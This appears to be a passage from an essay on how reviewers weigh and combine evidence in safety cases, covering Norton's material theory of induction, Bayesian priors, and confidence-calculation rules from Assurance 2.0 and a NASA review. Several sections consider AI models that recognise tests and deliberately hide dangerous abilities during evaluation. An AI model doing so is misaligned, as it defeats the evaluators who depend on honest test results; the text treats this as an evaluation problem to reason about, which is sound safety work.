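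Putting confirmation first is much easier to defend, provided that the likelihoods allow for faulty tests and shared flaws. Letting confirmation decide is then no more objectionable than ranking boxes by volume without giving extra points for height, which volume already includes. Stegenga defends non-dictatorship by arguing that scientists should consider all the available evidence. This makes sense in his theorem, where ignoring a voter means ignoring some of the evidence, but it does not apply to a ranking by confirmation, which can take every result into account.

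A Bayesian can also avoid Stegenga's theorem about hypotheses by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and ranking the hypotheses by the results. Suppose two hypotheses have priors of 0.6 and 0.4. If their likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.9, the second ranks higher (0.36 against 0.30). If their likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.6, the first does (0.30 against 0.24). The order of the priors and the order of the likelihoods are the same in both cases, so a rule that used only those orders could not distinguish them. Okasha shows that the Bayesian rule avoids the theorem because it uses more than these orders, and that the limits on the values probabilities can take would not have been enough. Stegenga accepts that his theorem does not apply where scientists have such numbers, but he thinks they often don't.

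Lehtinen replies that scientists usually know something about how reliable and relevant each kind of evidence is, and should not discard this information just because it is incomplete. He gives an example with three kinds of evidence and three hypotheses. When each kind of evidence has a weight of 1, the hypotheses score 1.1, 1.9 and 1.3, so the second scores highest. He then supposes that the third kind of evidence turns out to be extremely reliable and the other two unreliable, and changes the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The third hypothesis now scores highest, at 1.03, while the others score about 0.2 each.

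He also argues that anyone who chooses which kinds of evidence to include has already compared them, since leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. This is a good reply to the claim that scientists can't make any comparisons at all, but it gives the reviewer little help in ranking the items in her dossier. By scoring confirmation, reliability and quantity, she has decided that all three matter. All the weights she tried fit that decision, yet they put different items first. Lehtinen agrees that there is no algorithm for judging how much each criterion or kind of evidence should count. If scientists know nothing about how the different kinds compare, he advises them to look for that information before combining the evidence.

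## Does the strength of evidence depend on local facts?

Lehtinen's advice to look for information about how different kinds of evidence compare assumes that someone can find it. The philosopher of science John Norton argues that the strength of evidence always depends on facts about the subject under study, and that no general rule can replace those facts. If he is right, reviewers may be able to rank evidence in one subject but not in another.

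### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. The first is so safe that chemistry textbooks give elements' melting points based on measurements of a few samples. The second is poor, although it has the same form: some A's are B, so all A's are B.

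The difference comes from chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. The uniformity of elements is a warranting fact, meaning a fact about a particular subject that justifies an inference in that subject. It also limits the inference's strength. Some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, so the inference about bismuth is very safe but not certain.

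Adding a condition to a general rule, such as that the A's must be uniform, doesn't remove the need for local facts. Samples of bismuth are uniform in some respects and not in others, and we need chemistry to know which respects matter.

Norton's book *The Material Theory of Induction* gives a longer example. Marie Curie had only specks of radium chloride, but she concluded from their crystal form that all radium chloride would crystallise in the same way. Mineralogists had already established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. They had found no such fact about the size of crystals, so she could not conclude that all radium chloride comes in specks. The specks also had many other properties, such as being in Paris and having been prepared by Curie. In *Author's responses* (2021), Norton points out that the inference would have failed for almost any property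 except the one she chose. After a critic objected to his account, he also limited Curie's conclusion to samples prepared under comparable conditions.

An inference can go wrong even when the facts support it. If every past winter in some place has been snowy and the climate is stable, we can reasonably expect snow next winter, and a winter without snow would be bad luck. If the climate is warming, the same record no longer supports the prediction, even if snow happens to fall. Similarly, when a system fails after reviewers have approved it, the evidence may have been good and the outcome unlucky, or the evidence may never have supported the claim.

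### Are there general rules of evidence?

Norton argues that each of the best-known general rules of evidence depends on local facts wherever it succeeds. One such rule is to trust the results of reliable methods, but a method can be reliable for one purpose and useless for another. Reading the entrails of a sacrificed animal does not predict the future, though Norton allows that it might reveal the health of the animal's flock. Similarly, a developer who has shown that a test works on one model still has to argue in the next model's safety case that the test works on that model too.

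Another rule is to trust a claim that has passed a severe test, meaning one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Suppose a lamp won't light and someone blames the bulb. Replacing the bulb is a good test, because a new bulb would rarely fix a lamp that had a different fault. People know this from experience with lamps, not from the definition of a severe test.

In a third example, Galileo found that a falling body covers distances in the ratios 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive equal intervals of time. These four numbers alone do not determine the next one. It would be 9 if they are the odd numbers, 11 if they are the odd primes with 1 included, or 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645. But Galileo also knew that the ratios stay the same whatever unit of time he uses. If he doubles the unit, the first two distances add up to 4 and the next two to 12, which are still in the ratio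 1 to 3. The following two must then add up to 20, as 9 and 11 do. The odd primes would give 11 and 13, which add up to 24.

Norton also makes the general argument that every inductive rule relies on an assumption about facts. The conclusion of an inductive inference goes beyond its premises, so for any inductive rule there are possible worlds in which using it would regularly lead to false conclusions. Anyone who uses the rule assumes that the actual world is not one of them. A universal rule would need a fact that holds in every subject. John Stuart Mill proposed the uniformity of nature, but nature is uniform in only a few respects. A principle has to name those respects to be precise enough to use, and then it applies only to certain subjects.

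The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half relies on the failure of past attempts to find a universal fact, which does not prove that there isn't one, although reviewers can't use such a fact until someone finds it.

### Why not probability everywhere?

Norton counts Bayes' theorem among the rules that people wrongly treat as universal. One of his reasons is that probabilities represent complete ignorance badly. He takes an example from Keynes, in which someone knows only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no reason to think one more likely than another, she might give each a probability of one third. But she could also describe the possibilities as France and the British Isles, and then she would give France one half.

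A reviewer who has no idea whether a model has a dangerous ability can run into the same problem. If she treats "has the ability" and "lacks the ability" as equally likely, she will start with a 50 per cent chance that the model lacks it. If she splits the first possibility into "has it and shows it" and "has it and hides it", and treats all three as equally likely, she will start with a one in three chance that the model lacks it.

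Her list of possibilities can also change the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model that shows the ability would fail a test half the time, and a model that lacks or hides it would always fail. If these three possibilities are equally probable, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favour of the model lacking the ability. If she divides hiding into two kinds and treats all four possibilities as equally probable, the ratio falls to 1.2, even though she has learned nothing new.

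Norton's solution is to give every claim that might be true or false the same support when someone is completely ignorant. "Ireland or Great Britain" then gets as much support as "Ireland". Probabilities can't work this way, because the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Some Bayesians respond by using ranges. The statistician Peter Walley gives each uncertain claim a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Norton accepts that this is equivalent to his own solution here, but he expects any extended calculus of this kind to fail in other cases. But complete ignorance is an extreme case, and reviewers of a safety case nearly always know something about the system. The example shows that people should not use exact probabilities automatically, but it doesn't show that they should avoid them in safety cases.

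Norton's second reason is that a calculus can't determine the strength of evidence by itself. Suppose scientists have 10 simple hypotheses and 100 complicated ones, and one simple hypothesis and one complicated one fit the data equally well. If they give each group a total prior probability of one half, split evenly within the group, each simple hypothesis starts ten times as probable as each complicated one (1/20 against 1/200). The simple one that fits is still ten times as probable as its rival after the data come in. If they instead give all 110 hypotheses the same prior, which the rules of probability also allow, the simple one has no advantage.

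Norton argues that every calculus meeting fairly weak conditions has a similar gap. If a calculus used only the logical relations between statements, it would have to treat all the most detailed possibilities alike, because logic gives no reason to favour one of them. But people can always describe the possibilities in more detail, such as by dividing "she is in Boston" into particular places in Boston. Norton's result is that the strengths of support would keep changing as people added detail, unless the calculus was trivial and gave the same strengths everywhere. People could agree to stop at some level of detail, but they would need a reason from outside the calculus to choose that level.

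Many Bayesians already accept that priors come from outside the probability calculus, so this result need not trouble them much. But it does mean that, even with a complete dossier, a reviewer cannot use a formula to calculate the strength of the evidence without further judgement.

Bayesians also argue that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. In their best-known argument, someone whose beliefs break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Norton replies that this assumes people will take either side of a bet at odds that match their beliefs. They might do so at a racetrack, but a reviewer could sensibly refuse both sides of a bet on a catastrophe.

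He also objects that any such proof must assume at least as much as it proves. This objection is weaker, because it applies to every valid deductive argument, and the premises may still be easier to accept than the conclusion.

### Where probabilities belong

Norton accepts probabilities where facts about the subject justify them. The clearest case is a chance process. If a coin is fair and the tosses are independent, the chance of at least one head in ten tosses is more than 0.99, and anyone who knows these facts should be that confident of seeing one. He also accepts probabilities in genetics and quantum physics, in studies that sample at random from a population, and in medical trials that assign patients to treatments at random.

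However, we need facts to support treating a sample as random. The doomsday argument treats the present as a random moment in the world's history. If the world will last T years in total, the chance of finding ourselves in any particular year is 1/T. Suppose the world has lasted t years so far, and we initially thought it equally probable that it would last t years or 10t years in total. The argument then makes it ten times as probable that the world is about to end as that it will last 10t years. Norton objects that no fact supports treating the present as a random sample, so the conclusion comes from the assumption and not from the evidence.

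### From failed tasks to a missing ability

The inference from "the model failed these tasks" to "the model lacks the ability" also needs facts to warrant it. The table compares it with an inference about a railway signalling relay, which engineers test with demands drawn at random from records of how the railway uses it.

| What the inference needs | The relay | The AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The trials represent real use | Engineers draw them at random from records of use | Testers choose the tasks, and attackers choose their own methods |
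| The result reflects the property in the claim | The relay either closes the circuit or doesn't | The model may fail because of a poor prompt or missing tools |
| The system does not react to being tested | A relay can't recognise a test | A model may recognise a test and hold back |
| The system stays the same | The design is fixed, and engineers can measure wear | The developer or users may add tools or further training |
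| The results extend to untried cases | The random draw justifies this | Someone must know how performance on different tasks is related |

The strength of the evidence about the relay comes mainly from the random draw. Engineers need to know that the records are accurate, that the pattern of use won't change and that they would notice a failure, but they don't need a theory of why relays fail. They can then use the rule for failure-free trials to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

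AI developers can draw at random too. If they pick 200 tasks this way from a large pool and the model fails them all, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would succeed at fewer than 1.5 per cent of the tasks in the pool under the same conditions. But this figure applies only to tasks drawn at random from the pool, and real attackers look for whatever works. A model that fails 99 per cent of the tasks could still be dangerous if attackers can find the other 1 per cent.

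To draw a conclusion about the ability from results on the pool of tasks, the developer needs to know whether the ability is more like bismuth or more like wax. If breaking into networks depends on a single skill that every task requires, failing a good sample of tasks is strong evidence that the model lacks it. If the ability is a mixture of skills that a model can have in different combinations, failing some tasks is much weaker evidence about the others.

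There is evidence that measurements of at least one ability generalise poorly. GPT-5.4's success at recognising tests depended so heavily on which question Li and colleagues asked that its answers to one were a poor guide to its answers to another.

A developer also has to decide which description of the failures to generalise, as Curie did with her crystals. The results show that the model failed with particular prompts and tools, within a particular time limit. Concluding that it would also fail under comparable conditions requires fewer warranting facts than concluding that it lacks the ability altogether. The narrower conclusion may be enough if the developer controls the conditions of deployment.

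Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into one well-defended network without help, it has the ability, and the testers don't need to show that their tasks were representative.

Norton recommends turning doubts about a rule into doubts about a fact, because people can investigate facts. Suppose a reviewer doubts that a model's failure shows inability. She will learn more by asking whether the model had the tools it needed, or whether the tests detect the ability in other models that certainly have it, than by asking how far she can trust such inferences in general.

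Sometimes nobody can yet establish the fact. For example, the developer may have no good way to tell whether the model was hiding what it can do. Norton describes how scientists in this position adopt the missing fact as a hypothesis and take on an "evidential debt", meaning that they have to support the hypothesis with later work. A developer could do the same by stating that its conclusion holds only if the model was not hiding what it can do. The reviewer would then know what the developer still has to show.

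### What follows for ranking

Norton's examples come mostly from science, so applying his theory to the ranking of evidence in a safety case is an inference. If facts about a subject determine how strong evidence is, a reviewer can compare two items of evidence when the same facts bear on both. For example, a random sample of 3,000 demands on a relay is stronger evidence that the relay is reliable than a random sample of 300 from the same records, if neither contains a failure. Similarly, suppose an automated program and a team of security experts test a model on the same tasks, but the experts give it better tools and more help. If the extra help never makes the model do worse and it still fails, the experts' result is at least as strong as the program's. The reviewer can see this without knowing exact probabilities.

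The internal study in the dossier about computer networks is harder to rank, because its strength depends on how a neural network stores its abilities. The facts about prompts and tools that support the comparison between the experts and the program don't help her determine this. She would need another fact that connects the two kinds of evidence, such as how often each method has detected an ability that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

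When random sampling justifies the probabilities for a relay and a vaccine, a likelihood ratio of 9 changes the odds by the same factor for both. But Norton's theory does not guarantee that support can be measured this way in every subject. He argues that a single number is the wrong kind of thing to represent support for claims about the spin of electrons. A common scale across subjects may still be possible, but anyone who proposes one has to say which facts justify it.

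Some facts may justify only a partial order. Matthew Parker proposed one for an imaginary lottery that draws from all the positive whole numbers and favours none of them. In his system, a multiple of four is less likely to win than an even number, because the multiples of four are only some of the even numbers. But he doesn't rank even and odd numbers against each other. Norton prefers a system that gives all three outcomes the same chance, but says he would happily accept Parker's if further analysis showed that the facts require it. On Norton's theory, therefore, a reviewer's work may be complete even if she leaves two items of evidence unranked.

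### The regress of warranting facts

If an inference is good only because of some fact, someone has to establish that fact. On Norton's theory this takes a further inference, which needs its own fact to warrant it, and so on. In 2003 Norton replied that following these chains is ordinary scientific work. He said they might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience, but left open how they actually end.

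At a symposium in 2008, the philosophers John Worrall and Tom Kelly argued that the problem remained. Norton (2024), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, concedes that they were right and that his first answer was too hasty, though he still thinks its basic idea was sound. In his later answer, the chains need not end, because facts can support each other like the stones in an arch. For example, archaeologists check radiocarbon dates and historical records against each other.

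Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn object that each warranting fact needs a more general fact to support it, until the chain reaches a sweeping claim about the uniformity of nature that can only support itself. Norton replies that support in real science has no such hierarchy, and that every central claim of a mature science has identifiable support.

This is a reasonable defence of chemistry, where generations of researchers have checked one result against another. It helps much less with testing AI models, where there are fewer independent methods and they may share the same faults. Two tests that both miss hidden abilities will agree with each other without either being a check on the other.

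Norton argues that rival bodies of mutually supporting claims don't stay evenly matched for long, because an advantage in evidence tends to grow. One of his examples is dowsing, or searching for water or minerals with a rod. Critics took four centuries to reduce it to a pseudoscience, and reviewers usually have to decide much sooner.

### Defences of general rules

Alan Baker accepts that general rules have exceptions but suggests using them as defaults, to be followed until there is a reason not to. Norton replies that a default should usually be right, but "all observed A's are B, so the next one will be" is wrong for most possible choices of A and B. The rule seems better than it is because people use facts they already know to choose sensible examples.

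The disagreement affects who has the burden of proof. Under Baker's approach, a reviewer could accept that a model lacks an ability until somebody found a reason to distrust the tests. Under Norton's, the developer would first have to show that the tests support the conclusion. Norton's approach fits safety cases better because the developer has the burden of proof in a safety case.

Kevin Davey would keep one universal rule, that we should accept the best explanation of the evidence. Norton finds "explanation" too vague for a universal rule. A safety case reviewer might have the same difficulty. Lacking an ability and hiding it would both explain a model's failures, so to choose between them she needs to know how often models of that kind hide what they can do.

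Norton agrees that a reviewer can sometimes add the warranting fact to the premises and then rely only on the universal rules of deductive logic. But this usually fails because most warranting facts describe only what is generally true, so the conclusion can still be false when all the premises are true. For example, the uniformity of elements makes it very probable, but not certain, that the next sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C.

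Schurz and Thorn defend a general method on different grounds. They try to prove that induction is the best anyone can do, not that it is reliable. In their mathematical model, several methods predict a sequence of numbers. A "meta-inductive" method bases its predictions on those of the other methods, according to their past success, and they prove that this is optimal in the long run.

Such a method could give reviewers a universal way to rank sources of evidence, by comparing the track records of automated tests, experts and internal studies. But it needs many predictions whose outcomes become known, and claims that a model won't cause a catastrophe rarely provide these. The method might also only find the best of several bad tests.

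### Do facts settle everything?

Julian Reiss raises the opposite objection to Norton's theory, that local facts are not enough. He argues that people also need methodological norms, and gives the example of the stopping rule, the plan for when to end a test.

Suppose two testers each send a model 12 harmful requests, and it refuses 9 of them. They want to know whether it refuses more than half of such requests. The first tester planned to send exactly 12 requests, and the second planned to continue until the third failure to refuse, which came on the twelfth request. If the model really refused only half the time, the chance of a result at least this good would be 7.3 per cent under the first plan and 3.3 per cent under the second. A classical statistician who requires less than 5 per cent would accept the second tester's result but not the first's. A Bayesian would treat the two results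 as equally strong. The likelihood ratio for a refusal rate of 75 per cent over one of 50 per cent is about 4.8 in both cases.

The statisticians agree about everything that happened in the tests but disagree about how strong the evidence is. Norton replies that they have not agreed on all the relevant facts, because neither has shown that the facts of the case justify a Bayesian or a classical approach. Perhaps nothing does, in which case one or both are not entitled to their conclusions. This reply keeps his theory consistent, but it helps the reviewer only if someone can say what kind of fact would decide between the two approaches. Part of the disagreement is probably about what a measure of evidence is for, and more facts about the model would not settle that.

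### Can Bayesians put the facts into the numbers?

A Bayesian can accept that bismuth differs from wax and say that the difference belongs in the priors and likelihoods. Suppose a substance could melt at any of 100 equally likely temperatures. A chemist is 95 per cent sure that all samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, but only 5 per cent sure of this for wax. If the samples are not all alike, their melting points are independent. She then measures one sample of each.

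| | Bismuth | Wax |
|---|---|---|
| Prior that all samples melt at the temperature she finds | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Probability after one measurement | 95% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1,980 | about 105 |

Bayes's theorem gives very different results for bismuth and wax because the chemist has put different facts into it, so the two cases are not a counterexample to Bayesian reasoning. John Earman says that Norton undervalues the Bayesian account. Norton accepts this criticism as fair, because he objects only to the idea that Bayesian reasoning applies everywhere. In 2003 he had already described the likelihoods for a subject as a "mini-inductive logic" suited to its facts.

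Norton can still point out that the 95 and 5 per cent came from chemistry rather than Bayes' theorem, so two chemists who disagree about wax will have to settle the matter by studying wax. To this extent, the Bayesian answer moves the disagreement from the rule to the numbers. That is useful because once the chemists have written down their numbers, each can see exactly what the other believes and calculate how much difference their disagreement makes.

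When facts fix the numbers, as in the relay trials, Norton and a Bayesian would probably analyse the evidence in much the same way. They would differ over a claim such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that this model hides the ability" when nobody has studied how often such models do. A Bayesian who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief can use the 10 per cent to calculate a likelihood ratio and rank the evidence. Norton would say that no fact supports the figure, so the ranking reflects the reviewer's opinion rather than the strength of the evidence.

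A more cautious Bayesian would give a range, perhaps from 1 to 60 per cent, and leave two items unranked if their order depends on which value in the range is used. A follower of Norton would often leave the same items unranked in practice. The Bayesian, though, would expect further study to narrow the range until one item ranked higher, while Norton's theory allows that no fact about the model determines their order.

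## Can safety engineers put one number on the confidence an argument gives?

Safety engineers have to make decisions even if no one settles where their probabilities should come from. Some give each claim in a safety case a probability and use these to calculate how confident to be in the top claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the dangers of using either words or numbers to express confidence. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on overly optimistic numerical risk estimates, although engineers had serious worries about how the seals would behave in the cold.

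Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, uses probability only after reviewers have checked the argument in other ways.

### Logic and doubts before probability

An Assurance 2.0 argument consists of small steps. Each step has a parent claim, one or more subclaims that support it, and usually a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the support holds. For example, if the parent claim is that a system is safe, the subclaims might be that the developers have eliminated hazard A and hazard B, and the sideclaim that there are no other hazards. If the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true, the parent claim should follow by deductive logic. The argument is sound if every step meets this standard and the evidence justifies the claims at the bottom.

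Reviewers also search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim or a step if correct. The developer has to refute each defeater, fix the problem, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The aim is a case so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision. Reviewers calculate probabilities only after the case meets that standard.

In the 2024 version of an earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement. A reviewer should ask how well the evidence and argument support the top claim, how thoroughly people have looked for doubts and resolved them, and how much risk the remaining doubts pose. One such doubt is that a system that can tolerate two faults might encounter three. Their 2025 report keeps this position and offers probability as a supplement, mainly for comparing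 arguments and deciding where more work is worthwhile.

### Accepting evidence and stating confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby separate what engineers measure from what they conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of returning planes and 1.11 in the engines. The counts were correct, but they didn't show that the fuselage needed armour most, because they covered only planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had probably not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where there were no holes.

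Engineers first state a useful conclusion, then use a confirmation measure to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. If the measure passes a threshold, they report the conclusion's posterior probability as their confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a software testing example with made-up figures, using a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram that shows which uncertain quantities depend on which others, with probabilities attached. In the example, a correct system passes the tests 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.1 per cent of the time, partly because the procedure for judging the test results is often wrong. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore only about 3. But a system that passes is 99.5 per cent likely to be correct, because the prior probability was already 98.5 per cent. Even a system that fails is 59 per cent likely to be correct.

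They then suppose that engineers test the system only if its specification looks easy to test against. An incorrect system now passes only 13.3 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5. But the posterior rises only from 99.49 to 99.85 per cent, so someone looking at it alone could easily miss how much better the tests had become.

Setting a threshold again requires choosing a measure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation measures can rank evidence differently, but expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. This is too hopeful for claims that are already probable. They find Keynes's measure attractive because reviewers can estimate it in two ways and check that the answers match. But it is the logarithm of the ratio measure, so even a proof of a probable claim would fail to meet a threshold that was demanding for an improbable one. They also recommend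 Good's measure, which avoids this problem, and advise against applying any numerical threshold rigidly.

### Why the old rules gave such low numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby used to offer two rules for calculating confidence in a parent claim. The product rule multiplies together the confidence in each subclaim. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubt in each subclaim, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious because it allows for the subclaims being related in any way.

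Suppose an argument rests on 100 claims, and a reviewer is 99 per cent confident in each. The product rule gives 37 per cent confidence in the top claim, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. Both results are the same whether the argument has one step with 100 subclaims or groups them into ten steps of ten. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the calculated confidence falls at every level and hardly depends on the structure of the argument.

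A low number can be right, however. If the top claim requires all 100 claims to be true, and they are independent, 37 per cent is the correct probability. The old rules give wrong numbers when subclaims support their parent in some other way, for example when two different methods check for the same fault.

### Rules for different kinds of argument

In the new method, a reviewer considers the ways a parent claim could be false and asks how much of this doubt the subclaims remove. The rule depends on how the subclaims relate to one another.

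If the subclaims are diverse and independent, the reviewer multiplies her doubts about them. Suppose the parent claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. Engineers test the program and also use static analysis, which examines code without running it. If the reviewer has 5 per cent doubt about the testing and 10 per cent doubt about the analysis, her combined doubt is 0.5 per cent.

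If the subclaims cover separate parts of the problem, she takes a weighted average of her confidence in each. Suppose 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 per cent from a second alone, and 10 per cent from everything else, including both at once. If her confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, the average is 90.5 per cent.

If one subclaim removes every doubt that another removes, the second adds nothing, so the engineer uses the larger of the two confidence values. Bloomfield and Rushby see little practical use for such arguments, but this rule gives a cautious answer when nobody can show that two subclaims are independent.

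Sometimes each subclaim depends on the success of the one before. For example, to switch off a faulty system in time, operators must detect the fault, decide what to do and then act. The old product rule still applies in this case. The reviewer estimates the confidence in each stage, given that the earlier stages have succeeded, and multiplies these values together.

Whichever rule she uses, she then multiplies the result by her confidence in the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules, before this last step, for three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

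| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, relation unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on those before | Multiply 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate parts, equal weights | Average | 0.85 |
| Separate parts, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
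| One covers the others | Take the largest | 0.90 |
| Diverse and independent | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

With the same three confidences, the doubt about the parent claim ranges from 0.3 to 45 per cent, a factor of 150, depending on the rule. (The figures of 0.89 and 0.95 are the later confidences, given that the earlier stages have succeeded.) A reviewer who sees only the final number can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the choice of rule.

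### When nobody knows the overlap

Choosing a rule for combining confidence is hardest when engineers don't know how far two subclaims overlap. Suppose a reviewer has 49 per cent confidence in each. Her confidence in the parent claim should be 49 per cent if the subclaims remove exactly the same doubts, and 98 per cent if they remove entirely different ones. Multiplying the 51 per cent doubt left by each subclaim gives about 26 per cent doubt, or 74 per cent confidence, but that figure is justified only if the subclaims are independent.

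The range looks narrower for strong evidence. With confidences of 95 and 90 per cent, the answer must lie between 95 and 100 per cent. But safety decisions often depend on the small doubt that remains. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a formula for the overall risk, R, that allows for the argument being wrong:

R = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk without the argument)

If P is the confidence in the argument, the doubt is 1 − P. Suppose the risk of failure is one in a million if the argument is correct and one in a thousand otherwise. If the doubt is 0.5 per cent, the overall risk is about 6 in a million. If the doubt is 5 per cent, because the two subclaims overlap completely, the overall risk is about 51 in a million.

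Even when two subclaims are independent, multiplying doubts can make a claim look safer than it is. The rule works if each confidence is the probability that one line of evidence is enough to guarantee the parent claim. But Bloomfield and Rushby take the confidence in evidence from the posterior probability, which includes the reviewer's prior confidence. Suppose the reviewer was 80 per cent confident that there was no unreachable code before she saw any evidence. Testing alone would raise this to 95 per cent, and static analysis alone to 90 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the two together raise it to 97.7 per cent if they are independent, which leaves a doubt of 2.3 per cent. Multiplying the separate doubts of 5 and 10 per cent gives 0.5 per cent, because it counts her initial confidence twice.

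If she had started at 90 per cent confidence, the static analysis would have added nothing, yet multiplying the doubts would still have cut the doubt from 5 to 0.5 per cent. The confirmation check should detect evidence as useless as this, but it would not correct the error in the milder case.

The weighted average can overstate confidence that developers have eliminated every hazard. Suppose a system faces 20 hazards of equal weight, and the reviewer is 95 per cent confident that the developers have eliminated each one. The average is also 95 per cent. If exactly one of the hazards would otherwise arise, and each is equally likely to be that one, 95 per cent is the probability that the developers have eliminated it. But if the hazards are independent, the claim that the developers have eliminated all 20 has only about a 36 per cent probability of being true. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge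 that their rules depart from the usual way of combining claims that must all be true, but they still define confidence as the probability that a claim is true.

### NASA's study of confidence calculations

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related theories, which give a claim more than one value, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their technique with a single worked example that gave a plausible result.

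Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reproduced these examples where they could and then altered them. They kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse of the technique. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three papers, two had no worked example they could reproduce and one had an unsuitable example. Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that all the techniques failed is therefore slightly too strong.

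In several counterexamples, strong evidence about some hazards hid a serious problem with another. One argument covered 21 hazards, with good evidence about each, and the technique scored the sufficiency of that evidence at 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence for one hazard so that it strongly suggested the developers had not eliminated it. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable.

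They also found that the result could depend on how engineers divided up the hazards. In the same argument, they merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which made the argument unacceptable. They seem to have reached 0.079 by mistake, adding the scores for the three remaining hazards and dividing by 21 instead of 3. The correct average is 0.555, still well above the remaining uncertainty of 0.075, so the argument would probably have stayed acceptable. Their objection still holds, since merging hazards should not lower the score at all, but the effect is much smaller than they report.

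In another example, the original authors were 85 per cent confident that the list of hazards was complete, and their technique gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. Even for a reviewer who completely distrusted the hazard analysis, the technique would still have rated the system as very probably safe.

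Some techniques failed because they relied on the wrong questions. One rated the quality of a hazard log by whether a different person had checked it and whether there was information about the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get a very high rating for their log, because the records of their incompetence counted as information. Another technique treated the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failure was very rare from one whose worst failure was common, even though the expected harm differed by a factor of about a million.

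Only two of the techniques came with empirical tests. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments, and their judgements typically differed from the technique's results by roughly one step on a five-point scale. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway found neither result strong enough to justify using a technique to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They suggested testing whether different people get similar answers, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar answers, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Agreement between people is not enough, because a technique that always returned "medium confidence" would pass that test.

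### Does Assurance 2.0 escape the criticism?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these techniques fail because they use probability in place of logic. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would not accept a subclaim if the evidence strongly suggested it was false. The argument would then be unsound, so they would stop before calculating anything.

This answer works well for the extreme cases, but less well for a subclaim that is weak yet still acceptable. If a reviewer has 99 per cent confidence in 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims and 70 per cent in the other, the average is 97.6 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a probabilistic assessment will reveal weak subclaims like this one, but the reviewer would have to look at the individual numbers to find it, because it barely lowers the average.

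They call the objection about dividing up hazards contrived. They say that engineers usually have natural reasons for dividing a claim in a certain way, and that splitting a test campaign into ten parts would lower the confidence in each part. But Graydon and Holloway's example split the hazards, not the evidence, so confidence in each part need not fall. The weighted average is a better defence. Suppose two subclaims have equal weights and confidences of 95 and 50 per cent. Their average is 72.5 per cent. If engineers split the stronger subclaim into ten and give all eleven subclaims equal weight, the average rises to 90.9 per cent. If they divide the original weight among the ten instead, it stays at 72.5 per cent. The rule then passes the test, provided that someone can justify the weights.

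Bloomfield and Rushby handle the incomplete hazard list by multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim that the list is complete. This gives 76.5 per cent with the original figure of 85 per cent for completeness, and less than 0.1 per cent when confidence in completeness is 0.1 per cent. They consider such values appropriate. The values are appropriate as lower limits on confidence, but a system can be safe even if its hazard list is incomplete. A reviewer who read the lower result as the probability that the system is safe would conclude that it was almost certainly unsafe, when she had learned only that the analysis was worthless.

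The same difficulty affects their example of unreachable code. Multiplying the doubts gave 99.5 per cent confidence, but if the reviewer is only 90 per cent sure that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, the final figure falls to about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the 95 per cent she would have from the testing alone. Even if the methods overlapped completely, she would still have the testing, so her overall confidence should be about 99 per cent (90 per cent of 99.5 plus 10 per cent of 95).

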